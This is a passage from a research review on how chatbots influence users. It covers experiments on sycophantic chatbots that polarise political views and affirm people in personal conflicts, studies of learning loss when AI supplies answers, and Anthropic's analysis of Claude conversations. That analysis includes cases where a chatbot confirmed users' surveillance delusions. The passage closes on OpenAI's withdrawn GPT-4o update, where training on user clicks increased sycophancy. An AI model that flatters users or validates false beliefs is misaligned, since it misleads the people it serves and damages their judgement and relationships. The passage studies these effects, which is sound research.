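Recommendations that followed gender stereotypes made participants' choices more stereotyped than at baseline. Recommendations that went against stereotypes effectively reversed participants' bias, although they had less influence than the stereotyped ones. In two experiments, GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, turned the chosen traits into short descriptions of each person. Participants followed counter-stereotypical advice more readily as a description than as a bare list of traits.

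Allan and colleagues selected the traits in advance, so the results show how people respond to biased advice but not how biased GPT-3.5 is by default. Participants could also see the advice when they chose, so their choices, unlike the initial answers in the face experiment, could reflect compliance, learning or both. Giving them another set of faces without advice would help to distinguish compliance from learning.

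### What agreement adds to a fixed slant

The algorithms and images described so far had the same bias for everyone. A sycophantic chatbot sides with each user, so its bias varies from user to user. This can change the effect on a population even when each person's views shift by the same amount.

Suppose one person rates stricter gun laws 7 out of 10 and another rates them 3. A source that always favours stricter laws moves each rating up by half a point, to 7.5 and 3.5. The average rises from 5 to 5.5, and the gap stays at four points. A sycophantic chatbot moves each person half a point in the direction they already lean, to 7.5 and 2.5. The average stays at 5, but the gap grows to five points.

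A study that measures only average opinion would therefore miss the effect of agreement. One that includes only supporters of gun laws could not distinguish this effect from that of a fixed slant toward those laws, because supporters would get the same content from either system. To isolate the effect of agreement, a study needs people on both sides of the issue, or a comparison with replies that don't depend on the user's view.

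Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 participants, with reasonably balanced numbers of Democrats and Republicans. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, one experiment had people discuss gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to validate some participants' views and question others'. A control group talked with it about cats and dogs. The other experiments added topics such as abortion and immigration, and newer models including GPT-5.

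Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeing chatbots made them less extreme and less certain. A fixed slant in the chatbots is an unlikely explanation, since it would have made people on one side of an issue more extreme and people on the other side more moderate. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, people also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

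To find out what caused these effects, the researchers varied whether the chatbots gave facts or only expressed agreement or disagreement. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in extremity and certainty, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This is consistent with Chandra and colleagues' simulation, in which a chatbot could mislead a perfectly logical user by choosing which true facts to mention. Batista and Griffiths (2026) also model a rational user in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*.

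A sycophantic chatbot may therefore affect any one user much like a one-sided article, but people on opposite sides get opposite slants. Each may think their version is fair, since participants regarded the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased.

### Agreement about personal conflicts

Many users ask chatbots for advice about arguments with friends or relatives, and the models often take the user's side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. When users of a Reddit forum had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

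Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute of this kind and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. Afterwards, participants used seven-point scales to rate how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

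| Experiment | Participants | Being in the right, sycophantic minus disapproving | Willingness to repair, sycophantic minus disapproving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The margins of error for the live conversations imply an effect size (d) of roughly 0.6 for participants' belief that they were in the right and 0.25 for their willingness to repair. The effects may be smaller there because people know more about a real conflict than a chatbot can tell them. Participants who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault in 75% of their messages to the other person, compared with 50% for those who had received a sycophantic reply.

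Neither a warm tone nor labelling the reply as human-written significantly changed these judgements. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply influenced them just as much. The effects were stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective.

The size of these effects depends heavily on what the agreeing system is compared with. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give the instructions for the live conversations in an earlier preprint under the same title. One version of GPT-4o had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". If, for example, the first version raised people's ratings of their own behaviour by 0.3 points and the second lowered them by 0.7, the difference would be one point, the same as if the first had raised them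 by one point and the second had no effect.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline. They found that people often interpreted a neutral reply as approval, which makes such a baseline hard to design. They also report that the sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested a sycophantic chatbot against a neutral one. For the neutral chatbot, GPT-4o wrote an ordinary reply and a second step removed any affirming language. In a 1,099-person experiment on conflicts, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not increase blame towards the other person or reduce perspective-taking, compared with the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, but the result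 suggests that disapproval from their comparison chatbot could account for part of the difference they found.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the longest of these experiments. They randomly assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters, many involving possibly unwise behaviour, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. All three chatbots ran on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

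People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic chatbot than among users of the neutral one (d = 0.19). Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, averaging 5.51 compared with 5.70 (d = 0.20). They did not spend less time with other people.

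Of the four primary outcomes the researchers had named in advance, only the preference for advice from AI differed significantly between the sycophantic and neutral groups. The sycophantic chatbot did not detectably affect how well people felt other humans understood them, their willingness to consider that they might be wrong, or how favourably they rated themselves. People who used it were also no more certain of their views than those who used the neutral chatbot.

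Some of these results seem to conflict with those of Rathje and colleagues, who found greater certainty and more flattering self-ratings. But their participants discussed politics in a single session, while Ibrahim and colleagues' participants discussed personal problems over three weeks. The studies also used different comparison groups. One-sided facts may matter less for personal decisions, such as whether to end a friendship, than for political views.

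The difference in advice preference appeared early and persisted. The effects generally did not build up, unlike the bias in the face experiment. Of the ratings people gave after each conversation, only the feeling that the chatbot understood them increased over time, and it increased faster with the sycophantic chatbot.

Comparing the agreeing chatbot with a neutral one isolates the effect of active affirmation better than comparing it with a disapproving one. But this comparison covers only adaptation within a conversation, because the researchers reset the chat history each time. A commercial chatbot with stored memory could learn which kinds of agreement a particular user likes, and these experiments didn't test that. None of the sycophancy experiments described so far compared an agreeing chatbot with an equally one-sided source that took the same side with everyone. *AI-Supported Information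 Seeking* (2026), a preprint on attitudes to ranked-choice voting, comes closer by examining both biased information and sycophancy in one experiment.

### Users prefer the agreeing model

In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three kinds of chatbot, without knowing which was which. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

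Cheng and colleagues likewise found that people rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to use the model again. These results support the assumption, used in the simulations of approval-trained chatbots, that real users reward agreement, but they do not show that users reward harmful encouragement.

### Warning labels

If people are more easily influenced when they think a chatbot is objective, warning them that it isn't might help. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this in June 2026 with 2,610 people, who all talked to the same sycophantic version of GPT-4o about a real conflict. Three groups saw a banner above the chat throughout, and a control group saw none. The first group's banner said only that the chatbot was an AI. The second group's added that the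 chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third group's also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two more explicit warnings reduced people's trust in the chatbot's integrity (d = −0.18 and −0.16), how objective they thought it was (d = −0.11 for both) and their willingness to use it again. But no label significantly changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The labels also did not make people feel less understood by the chatbot, which the researchers suggest may be one reason its influence persisted.

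The label experiment does not rule out a small benefit from the explicit warnings. Given the margins of error, they could have reduced people's belief that they were in the right by up to about 0.2 standard deviations. That is around a third of the difference between the approving and disapproving chatbots in Cheng and colleagues' live conversations. Every participant in the label experiment used a sycophantic chatbot, so it could not measure how much the sycophancy influenced them.

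The warnings had only a small effect on perceived objectivity, which may explain why judgements barely changed. The general warnings about slanted writing assistants failed in much the same way.

### Conversational style and false health claims

A chatbot's manner can also make a claim more believable, even when the chatbot isn't agreeing with anything the user has said. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a test of this by the communication researchers Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people. Participants thought they were trying out a new health assistant. They sent it one of several sample questions, and it replied in either a more or a less conversational style with false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

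People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Users chose from prepared questions, so the experiment tested the style of the reply rather than adaptation to a person's beliefs, and it shows that a chatbot can mislead users without flattering them.

This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that a warm tone did not affect people's judgement of a dispute. People can judge a dispute by their own sense of right and wrong, but most have no independent way to assess a claim about cancer treatment and must decide whether to trust the source.

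Liao and Sundar also tested ways to encourage people to check answers. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some could click a button to verify the answer, and some had to click it before continuing. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked. Nearly half of those with the option to verify did so. They may have been more sceptical from the start, so comparing people who had to click with people who had no button is the better test of whether verification itself reduces misplaced trust.

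## Experiments on skill and knowledge after the system is taken away

People also use AI systems for work that would normally teach them something, such as homework or an unfamiliar programming task. In these cases, the influence to look for is a change in what they can later do without the system.

Suppose two equally able students would each score 30 out of 100 on a new topic before practising. One practises with a chatbot and gets 60% of the problems right, while the other practises alone and gets 40% right. On a later test without help, the chatbot user scores 40 and the other student scores 50. The chatbot raised the first student's performance, which is how well someone does a task with whatever help they have at the time. But it reduced their learning, the lasting change in what they can do, by 10 points compared with practising alone. Both students improved on their initial 30, so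 the chatbot user did not lose skill but gained less than they would have alone.

Only the test without the chatbot shows what a student has learned. If the first student had kept the chatbot for the test, a score of 60 could mean that the student had learned to solve the problems, or only that the chatbot could solve them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that psychologists distinguished performance from learning long before chatbots existed.

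### School mathematics with two kinds of chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) compared practice scores with unaided exam scores at a large high school in Turkey. The trial involved nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes, and its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics.

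In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked through practice problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and both parts counted towards their grades. The groups differed only in the help they had during practice. The control classes had their textbook and notes. Other classes also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. It ran on GPT-4, a 2023 model, with a short instruction to help the student solve the problem.

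A third set of classes had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with much longer instructions. For each problem, teachers supplied the correct solution and a list of common mistakes with advice on how to respond to them. The instructions told GPT-4 to ask what the student had tried and to give hints, but never the full solution.

The table gives scores out of 100. For the two chatbots, it adds the estimated effect to the control group's average.

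| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. Average scores were low, so the 17% drop is about five points out of 100, or a d of roughly 0.2. Students with GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high as the control group in practice, but their exam results were indistinguishable from the control group's. The safeguards prevented the loss but did not produce a gain. Judged by practice scores alone, both chatbots would have looked very successful.

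Both chatbots also narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students during practice. In the exam, the gap was back to its usual size.

### Copied answers or wrong ones

GPT Base could have harmed learning by teaching students incorrect methods or by letting them skip the work. To measure its accuracy, Bastani and colleagues sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It was right 51% of the time. Most of its mistakes were in the reasoning rather than the arithmetic.

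These mistakes lowered students' practice scores, but the researchers did not detect the lower scores on matching exam problems that would be expected if students had absorbed faulty reasoning. Arithmetic mistakes lowered practice scores about as much as reasoning mistakes did, although students following the solution should have caught more of the arithmetic ones. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were mostly copying. The students' messages support this, since those with GPT Base usually just asked for the answer. Students with GPT Tutor wrote more messages, and over the four sessions they increasingly asked for help with a step or offered their own attempt.

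The evidence for copying is good but leaves some room for the other explanation. On problems that GPT Base always got right, the estimated exam loss was 3.5 points, which was not statistically significant by itself. There was also weak evidence that arithmetic mistakes carried over to the exam. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and withheld them from students. A third chatbot that gave out correct solutions would have helped show which of these differences protected the students.

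### Programmers learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 52 programmers, mostly professionals or freelancers. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Shen did the research through its fellowship programme. The experiment tested a coding assistant, a kind of product Anthropic sells, although this one used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

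All the participants knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks using Trio. Everyone had instructions and web search, and 26 participants also had an AI assistant that could see their code and write the full solution on request. Afterwards, both groups took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

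According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%. Shen and Tamkin report a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which they describe as 17%, though it is closer to 15%. The effect size was large (d = 0.74), but with only 26 people in each group, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. The time limit may have made the difference look smaller than it was, since four people in the control group had not finished the second task when time ran out, while everyone with the assistant had. Some people also spent a long time on their questions to the assistant, up to 11 minutes in total.

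The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code). The typical control participant ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user, and more of the control group's errors came from misunderstanding Trio itself. Shen and Tamkin think fixing these errors taught people the material on the quiz. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary errors separately from access to AI.

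### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
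| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

People who asked for explanations or concepts scored about as well as the control group, or better, while those who handed over the coding or the debugging scored far worse. The people who wrote no code themselves finished fastest, so they at least traded learning for time. Those who repeatedly had the assistant fix things had the lowest scores and the longest times.

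These groups are tiny, and an average over two people means very little. People also chose how to use the assistant. A programmer who already understood the ideas behind Trio might ask better questions and also do better on the quiz, regardless of the assistant's help. Anthropic doesn't claim that the patterns are causal, and showing that they are would require randomly assigning people to different ways of working. The comparison between GPT Base and GPT Tutor comes close to this, because students were randomly assigned to a chatbot that withheld answers or one that didn't.

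Keeping the control group from using AI was difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the control group used it anyway, and about 25% did in the next pilot despite explicit warnings. The researchers then switched recruitment platforms and checked for AI use with screen recordings. Researchers who missed this cheating would tend to underestimate AI's effect on learning, because some of their control group would have used AI too.

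### Looking up political facts

Knowledge of facts shows a different pattern. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues found in a survey that as many as 13% of eligible voters in the United Kingdom used chatbots for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 general election. They then ran a randomised trial with 1,147 people to test whether chatbots left users less informed than a search engine would.

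Participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They researched two of these topics and then rated all the statements again. One group researched with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, all since superseded, and the other used internet search. The two topics each person did not research served as a baseline.

Research made people more likely to believe the true statements and less likely to believe the false ones, and it worked about equally well with chatbots and with search. The estimated effect of research was 0.26 on the model's scale, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with an uncertainty range of −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots could be about a third less effective than search or about 50% more effective, but there is no sign of a large loss. The chatbot group spent slightly less time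 researching, an average of 17.9 minutes compared with 19.8 for the search group.

Researching a topic also shifted people's political opinions. They agreed more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones, by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or search. If the chatbots had been compared only with search, they would have appeared to have no influence on opinions. Comparison with topics people had not researched shows that opinions shifted with both tools.

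In another study of 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction detectably changed what people came to believe, compared with the default GPT-4o. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which sycophantic chatbots made political attitudes more extreme. Perhaps a chatbot's agreement influences people less when they want to check particular facts than when they want to discuss an opinion.

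Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* also included a group with no outside help. In two experiments with nationally representative samples, on US crime rates and vaccine safety, people who used ChatGPT learned more than that group and about as much as people who used Google. People who read GPT-4o's history summaries even recalled more facts than people who read Wikipedia.

These results are consistent with those from mathematics and programming. People can also find facts in a search engine or an encyclopedia, so using one took little more mental work than using the chatbot. By contrast, the students in Turkey who had no chatbot had to solve the problems themselves.

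### Tutoring trials with positive results

Several trials have found that AI help can improve learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly gave 274 people hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints while they worked on algebra or statistics. Only the ChatGPT hints produced a statistically significant gain over no help, but the gains from the two kinds of hint did not differ significantly, so the trial does not show that ChatGPT's hints were better. According to The Decoder's *From AI to A+*, an experiment with nearly 1,200 participants by researchers at the University of Toronto and Microsoft also found that GPT-4 helped people learn mathematics.

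In autumn 2023, fewer than 200 students in an introductory physics course at Harvard took part in a trial of an AI tutor. The American broadcaster KQED reports that they learned more than twice as much, in less time, with the tutor in their dormitory as they did in their usual class. This tutor replaced a class, whereas GPT Base replaced practice without AI, which may be much harder to improve on than a class.

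*LLM Support for Tutors* describes a trial of Tutor CoPilot, which used GPT-4 to make suggestions to human tutors during remote lessons. Of the students whose tutors had it, 66% passed the tests at the end of their lessons, compared with 62% of the others. Students with inexperienced or poorly rated tutors benefited most. But results in end-of-year exams did not improve significantly.

The longest of these trials ran for five months in Taipei. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues taught Python to volunteers at ten high schools and analysed the results of 770 of them. Every student had the same chatbot, which was instructed to withhold answers until the student had made a substantial effort. Half the students received practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the others, a program chose the difficulty of each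 problem.

This program estimates how much a student knows and how quickly they learn, using their attempts at earlier problems and their conversations with the chatbot. It simulates many sequences of problems and gives the student the first problem from the sequence with the best predicted final performance. After each problem, it updates its estimates and runs the simulation again. Few if any real systems have come closer to the tutor trained on learning gains, described in the earlier discussion of what counts as teaching.

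Students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written final exam taken in person without AI. Chung and colleagues say that by some estimates this is worth as much as six to nine months of schooling, but it also means that the average student with the adaptive sequence outscored only about 56% of those with the fixed one. Students new to Python gained the most, according to the education news site The Hechinger Report. Because everyone had the chatbot, the trial did not test whether having one was better than having none.

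In *ML-Based Teaching Systems*, Spitzer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) reviewed 29 articles on systems in which a machine-learning model learns skills from experts' data and then teaches them to novices. They consider this especially useful for tacit knowledge, which experts can use but can't easily put into words. Their introductory example is the chess site Lichess, which takes players through their lost games and shows them what they should have played. The review organises ideas about such systems but does not test how much novices learn from them.

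### Who does the difficult part

In the two experiments that found losses, the system could do what the test later required. Students in Turkey had to solve problems on the exam, and GPT Base had solved problems for them. The largest gap on the Trio quiz was in debugging, and programmers with the assistant had fewer errors to debug. Where AI help improved learning or did no harm, people usually still had to do what the test would require. A student given a hint still has to finish the problem, and a Lichess player makes every move before the analysis begins.

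Whether effort helps people learn seems to depend on what the effort is for. The programmers who retyped the assistant's code by hand had similar quiz scores to those who pasted it. Retyping takes time but doesn't require any decision about how the code should work.

This explanation fits most of the results, but it comes from comparing trials that also differ in subject, age group and baseline. The best randomised evidence for it comes from GPT Tutor, which left students no better off than a textbook would have. Withholding answers may therefore prevent harm more reliably than it improves learning. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* makes the somewhat stronger claim that AI can help students manage their own learning if it is designed not to give answers and to direct them towards strategy and reflection.

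Unaided skill may matter less if people will always have the tool. Few people regret that calculators have made them worse at long division. Bastani and colleagues reply that ChatGPT covers a much wider range of intellectual work than a calculator and is often wrong, so its users need enough skill to check it. The argument about errors weakens as models become more accurate. But Shen and Tamkin similarly argue that people who supervise AI-written code in high-stakes systems have to recognise the mistakes that remain.

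### Whether learners notice

In a survey after the exam, students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam than the control group did. Students with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better, but they hadn't. Students who don't notice a loss have no reason to change how they use the chatbot, and its developer would see better practice scores and no complaints.

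The programmers seem to have been more aware of the difference. Those with the assistant rated their own learning lower than the control group did, and some said that they had been "lazy" or that they wished they had paid more attention to Trio. They were experienced adults who had just taken a hard quiz on material that some had never really read. Since most work doesn't end with a quiz, it matters that we don't know whether they would have noticed without one.

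### Short trials and early tests

Most of these experiments tested learning almost immediately, so they can't show whether the difference between the groups would later shrink or grow. The students in Turkey took each exam in the same session as the practice, and the programmers took their quiz minutes after finishing the tasks. The difference could shrink if both groups forget most of what they learned, or if people who had the assistant catch up as they keep using Trio. It could grow, since some teaching methods deliberately make practice harder to improve later results.

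Delayed tests are less common. *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students* reports a small randomised trial in which students prepared one case with a custom chatbot and another by traditional means. Faculty scored their written preparation and group discussion higher with the chatbot (d = 0.71 and 0.78). On a later recall test, students averaged 1.7 out of 2 for the chatbot case and 1.5 for the other, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). A two-point test is too coarse to show much about how long the benefit lasted, but the result gives no sign that the chatbot harmed retention.

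Most studies in the wider research were also short. Chung and colleagues examined 44 studies of ChatGPT and learning performance from an earlier meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies). Only 13 lasted more than eight weeks, and the typical group had about 36 students.

Another limit is the age of the models. A model that solved every practice problem would give students better solutions to copy, which could raise their practice scores without changing what they learn. A separate meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference in learning between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, but both models are now old. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses from coding agents, which write and correct whole programs with little human involvement, but they did not test any.

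All these trials also concern people learning something new. Longer observation is needed to find out whether experienced people lose skills they already have, as the doctors who had used AI to detect tumours may have done. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* notes that controlled studies can measure what people learn, but not on the scale at which people use AI, and that usage records from deployed systems have the scale, but cover only work done with the system and so don't show what people can do without it.

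## Observation of systems in everyday use

Companies that run chatbots hold records of millions of conversations from everyday use. Podcasts, hospital files and records of games can show what people do when no AI system is helping them. Such records cover people whom researchers could not ethically assign to a sycophantic chatbot, such as those in crisis. But researchers did not randomise who used AI or when, so each finding has other possible explanations that a randomised experiment would have ruled out.

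### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1,499,397 randomly sampled conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their two co-authors are at the University of Toronto. About 62% of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that has since been replaced.

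The researchers were looking for what they call situational disempowerment. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might lead this person to think that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above a forest they care about, or draft a public comment that misstates their position.

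Disempowerment differs somewhat from unintended influence. An accurate summary that shifts someone's politics would not count as disempowering. Losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, would count only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or act on their values.

A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation's potential to cause each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe.

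| Potential for | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The AI confirms delusions or gives fabricated information |
| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly asks the AI to judge right and wrong | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI |
| Action distortion | The user regularly delegates significant but isolated decisions | The user delegates many decisions in different parts of life |

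The rating for reality distortion depends mainly on what the chatbot wrote, while the other two ratings depend mostly on what the user delegated to it. For example, someone who asks a chatbot twenty times how to reply to a partner could get a high rating for action distortion even if every suggestion suited them.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious intent. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 conversations.

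Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of all conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two types of distortion was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate cases were more common. Sharma and colleagues examined 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential for action distortion, nearly 0.9% of the sample.

The overall rates are low partly because so many people use Claude for technical work. Software development made up about 40% of conversations. Fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any distortion, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

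In conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, the chatbot had usually agreed with something the user already believed, and it rarely fabricated claims outright. The beliefs were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling, and most of these conversations escalated as the user built on each confirmation. In some of the severe cases, users described coincidences and technical glitches as evidence of surveillance, and the chatbot replied with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In cases of action distortion, the chatbot most often wrote a complete script, such as a message to a romantic interest with instructions on when to send it.

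### What a transcript leaves out

Suppose a user writes that the neighbours are filming them, and the chatbot agrees. The transcript could be identical whether the user was already certain, became more certain because of the reply, or was testing the chatbot. To measure a change in belief, a researcher would need to know what the user believed before and after the reply, and what they would have believed without it. A transcript contains at most fragments of this information, and Sharma and colleagues could not follow users from one conversation to the next.

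The researchers looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message. They found signs of reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of action distortion in 0.018%. Some users had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of conspiracy theories that the chatbot had validated. Others had sent messages the chatbot had drafted and then written things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such signs of distorted value judgements.

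Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as probable lower bounds, because people may not notice a distortion or may not come back to report it. That is reasonable for the figures on regret. But a user who thanks the chatbot for opening their eyes may have already believed what it told them, so some apparent cases of reality distortion could involve beliefs that the chatbot did not change.

This method would also miss almost all of the influence of latent bias. Readers of GPT-4o's history summaries ended up on average a tenth of a point more liberal than readers of Wikipedia, but a reader whose views shift that little has no reason to mention it.

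### A company's model as the judge

Claude models took part in these conversations, and another Claude model rated them, partly to protect users' privacy. Sharma and colleagues did not view users' conversations without permission, and instead used a tool that gave them statistics and summaries of groups of similar conversations. The 1.5 million conversations were also too many for people to read.

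To check Opus 4.5's ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on the same seven scales. The two sets of ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. The 50 conversations came from users who had chosen to submit feedback, and the researchers deliberately included many that seemed severe.

A check of 50 conversations can't establish how accurate the model is on ordinary conversations, where severe cases are very rare. Suppose that 50 in every 100,000 conversations are truly severe and the model identifies all of them. If it also wrongly rates one in 4,000 of the others as severe, it adds about 25 false cases. The reported rate would then be 0.075%, almost exactly what the study found for reality distortion, although the true rate was 0.05%. An error that rare would probably not appear in 50 test conversations. There were also errors in the other direction,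 because the screening model discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus 4.5 would have rated moderate or severe for some kind of distortion.

Using related models to write and rate responses creates another problem. If Claude models tend to treat a certain kind of reassurance as reasonable, one will write it and another will rate its potential for distortion as low. Opus 4.5 also rated both the user's vulnerability and the potential for distortion from the same text. Sharma and colleagues found that the two rose together, but part of that association could come from Opus 4.5 treating distress as a sign of both.

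Anthropic also has an interest in the results, though they are not flattering to its product. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis because the conversations are private, but they can apply the rating instructions, which Sharma and colleagues published, to conversations from other chatbots. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

### Higher ratings and a rise over time

Anthropic keeps conversations longer when users rate them thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 of these rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common over the period, rising sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

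The rise in the potential for distortion came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, so the new models cannot be the whole explanation. People also discussed relationships and other personal subjects more often over time, but this doesn't fully explain the rise either, because the potential for distortion increased within those subjects too.

The strongest rival explanation is a change in who submits ratings and why. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, and 50 of them have potential for distortion. If a better model then leads to 400 fewer complaints about broken code, the same 50 conversations make up 8.3% of the total instead of 5%. Sharma and colleagues consider this kind of explanation but do not settle on a single cause.

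Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. This was true across subjects, so lower ratings for conversations about code can't alone explain it. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief also had above-average ratings. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words and showed signs of regret.

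These ratings cannot show what the same people would have thought of a more challenging reply. The randomised experiments on sycophancy made that comparison, and people preferred the agreeable chatbot there too.

Whether such ratings affect a chatbot depends on how its developer uses them. Developers often train a preference model to predict which replies people prefer, then use it to score the chatbot's replies during training. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. The model chose among 32 replies to each prompt, and its choices were about as disempowering as the average reply. So it did not favour disempowering replies, as the raw ratings might suggest it would, or avoid them.

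### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI trained a model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in the update to GPT-4o that it withdrew in April 2025. According to the company's explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several reward signals score the model's replies during training for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The model's behaviour therefore depends on how much weight each signal has.

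OpenAI believes that the clicks and the update's other changes weakened its main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also found that users' stored memories sometimes worsened sycophancy, but had no evidence that they did so broadly. In an earlier post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

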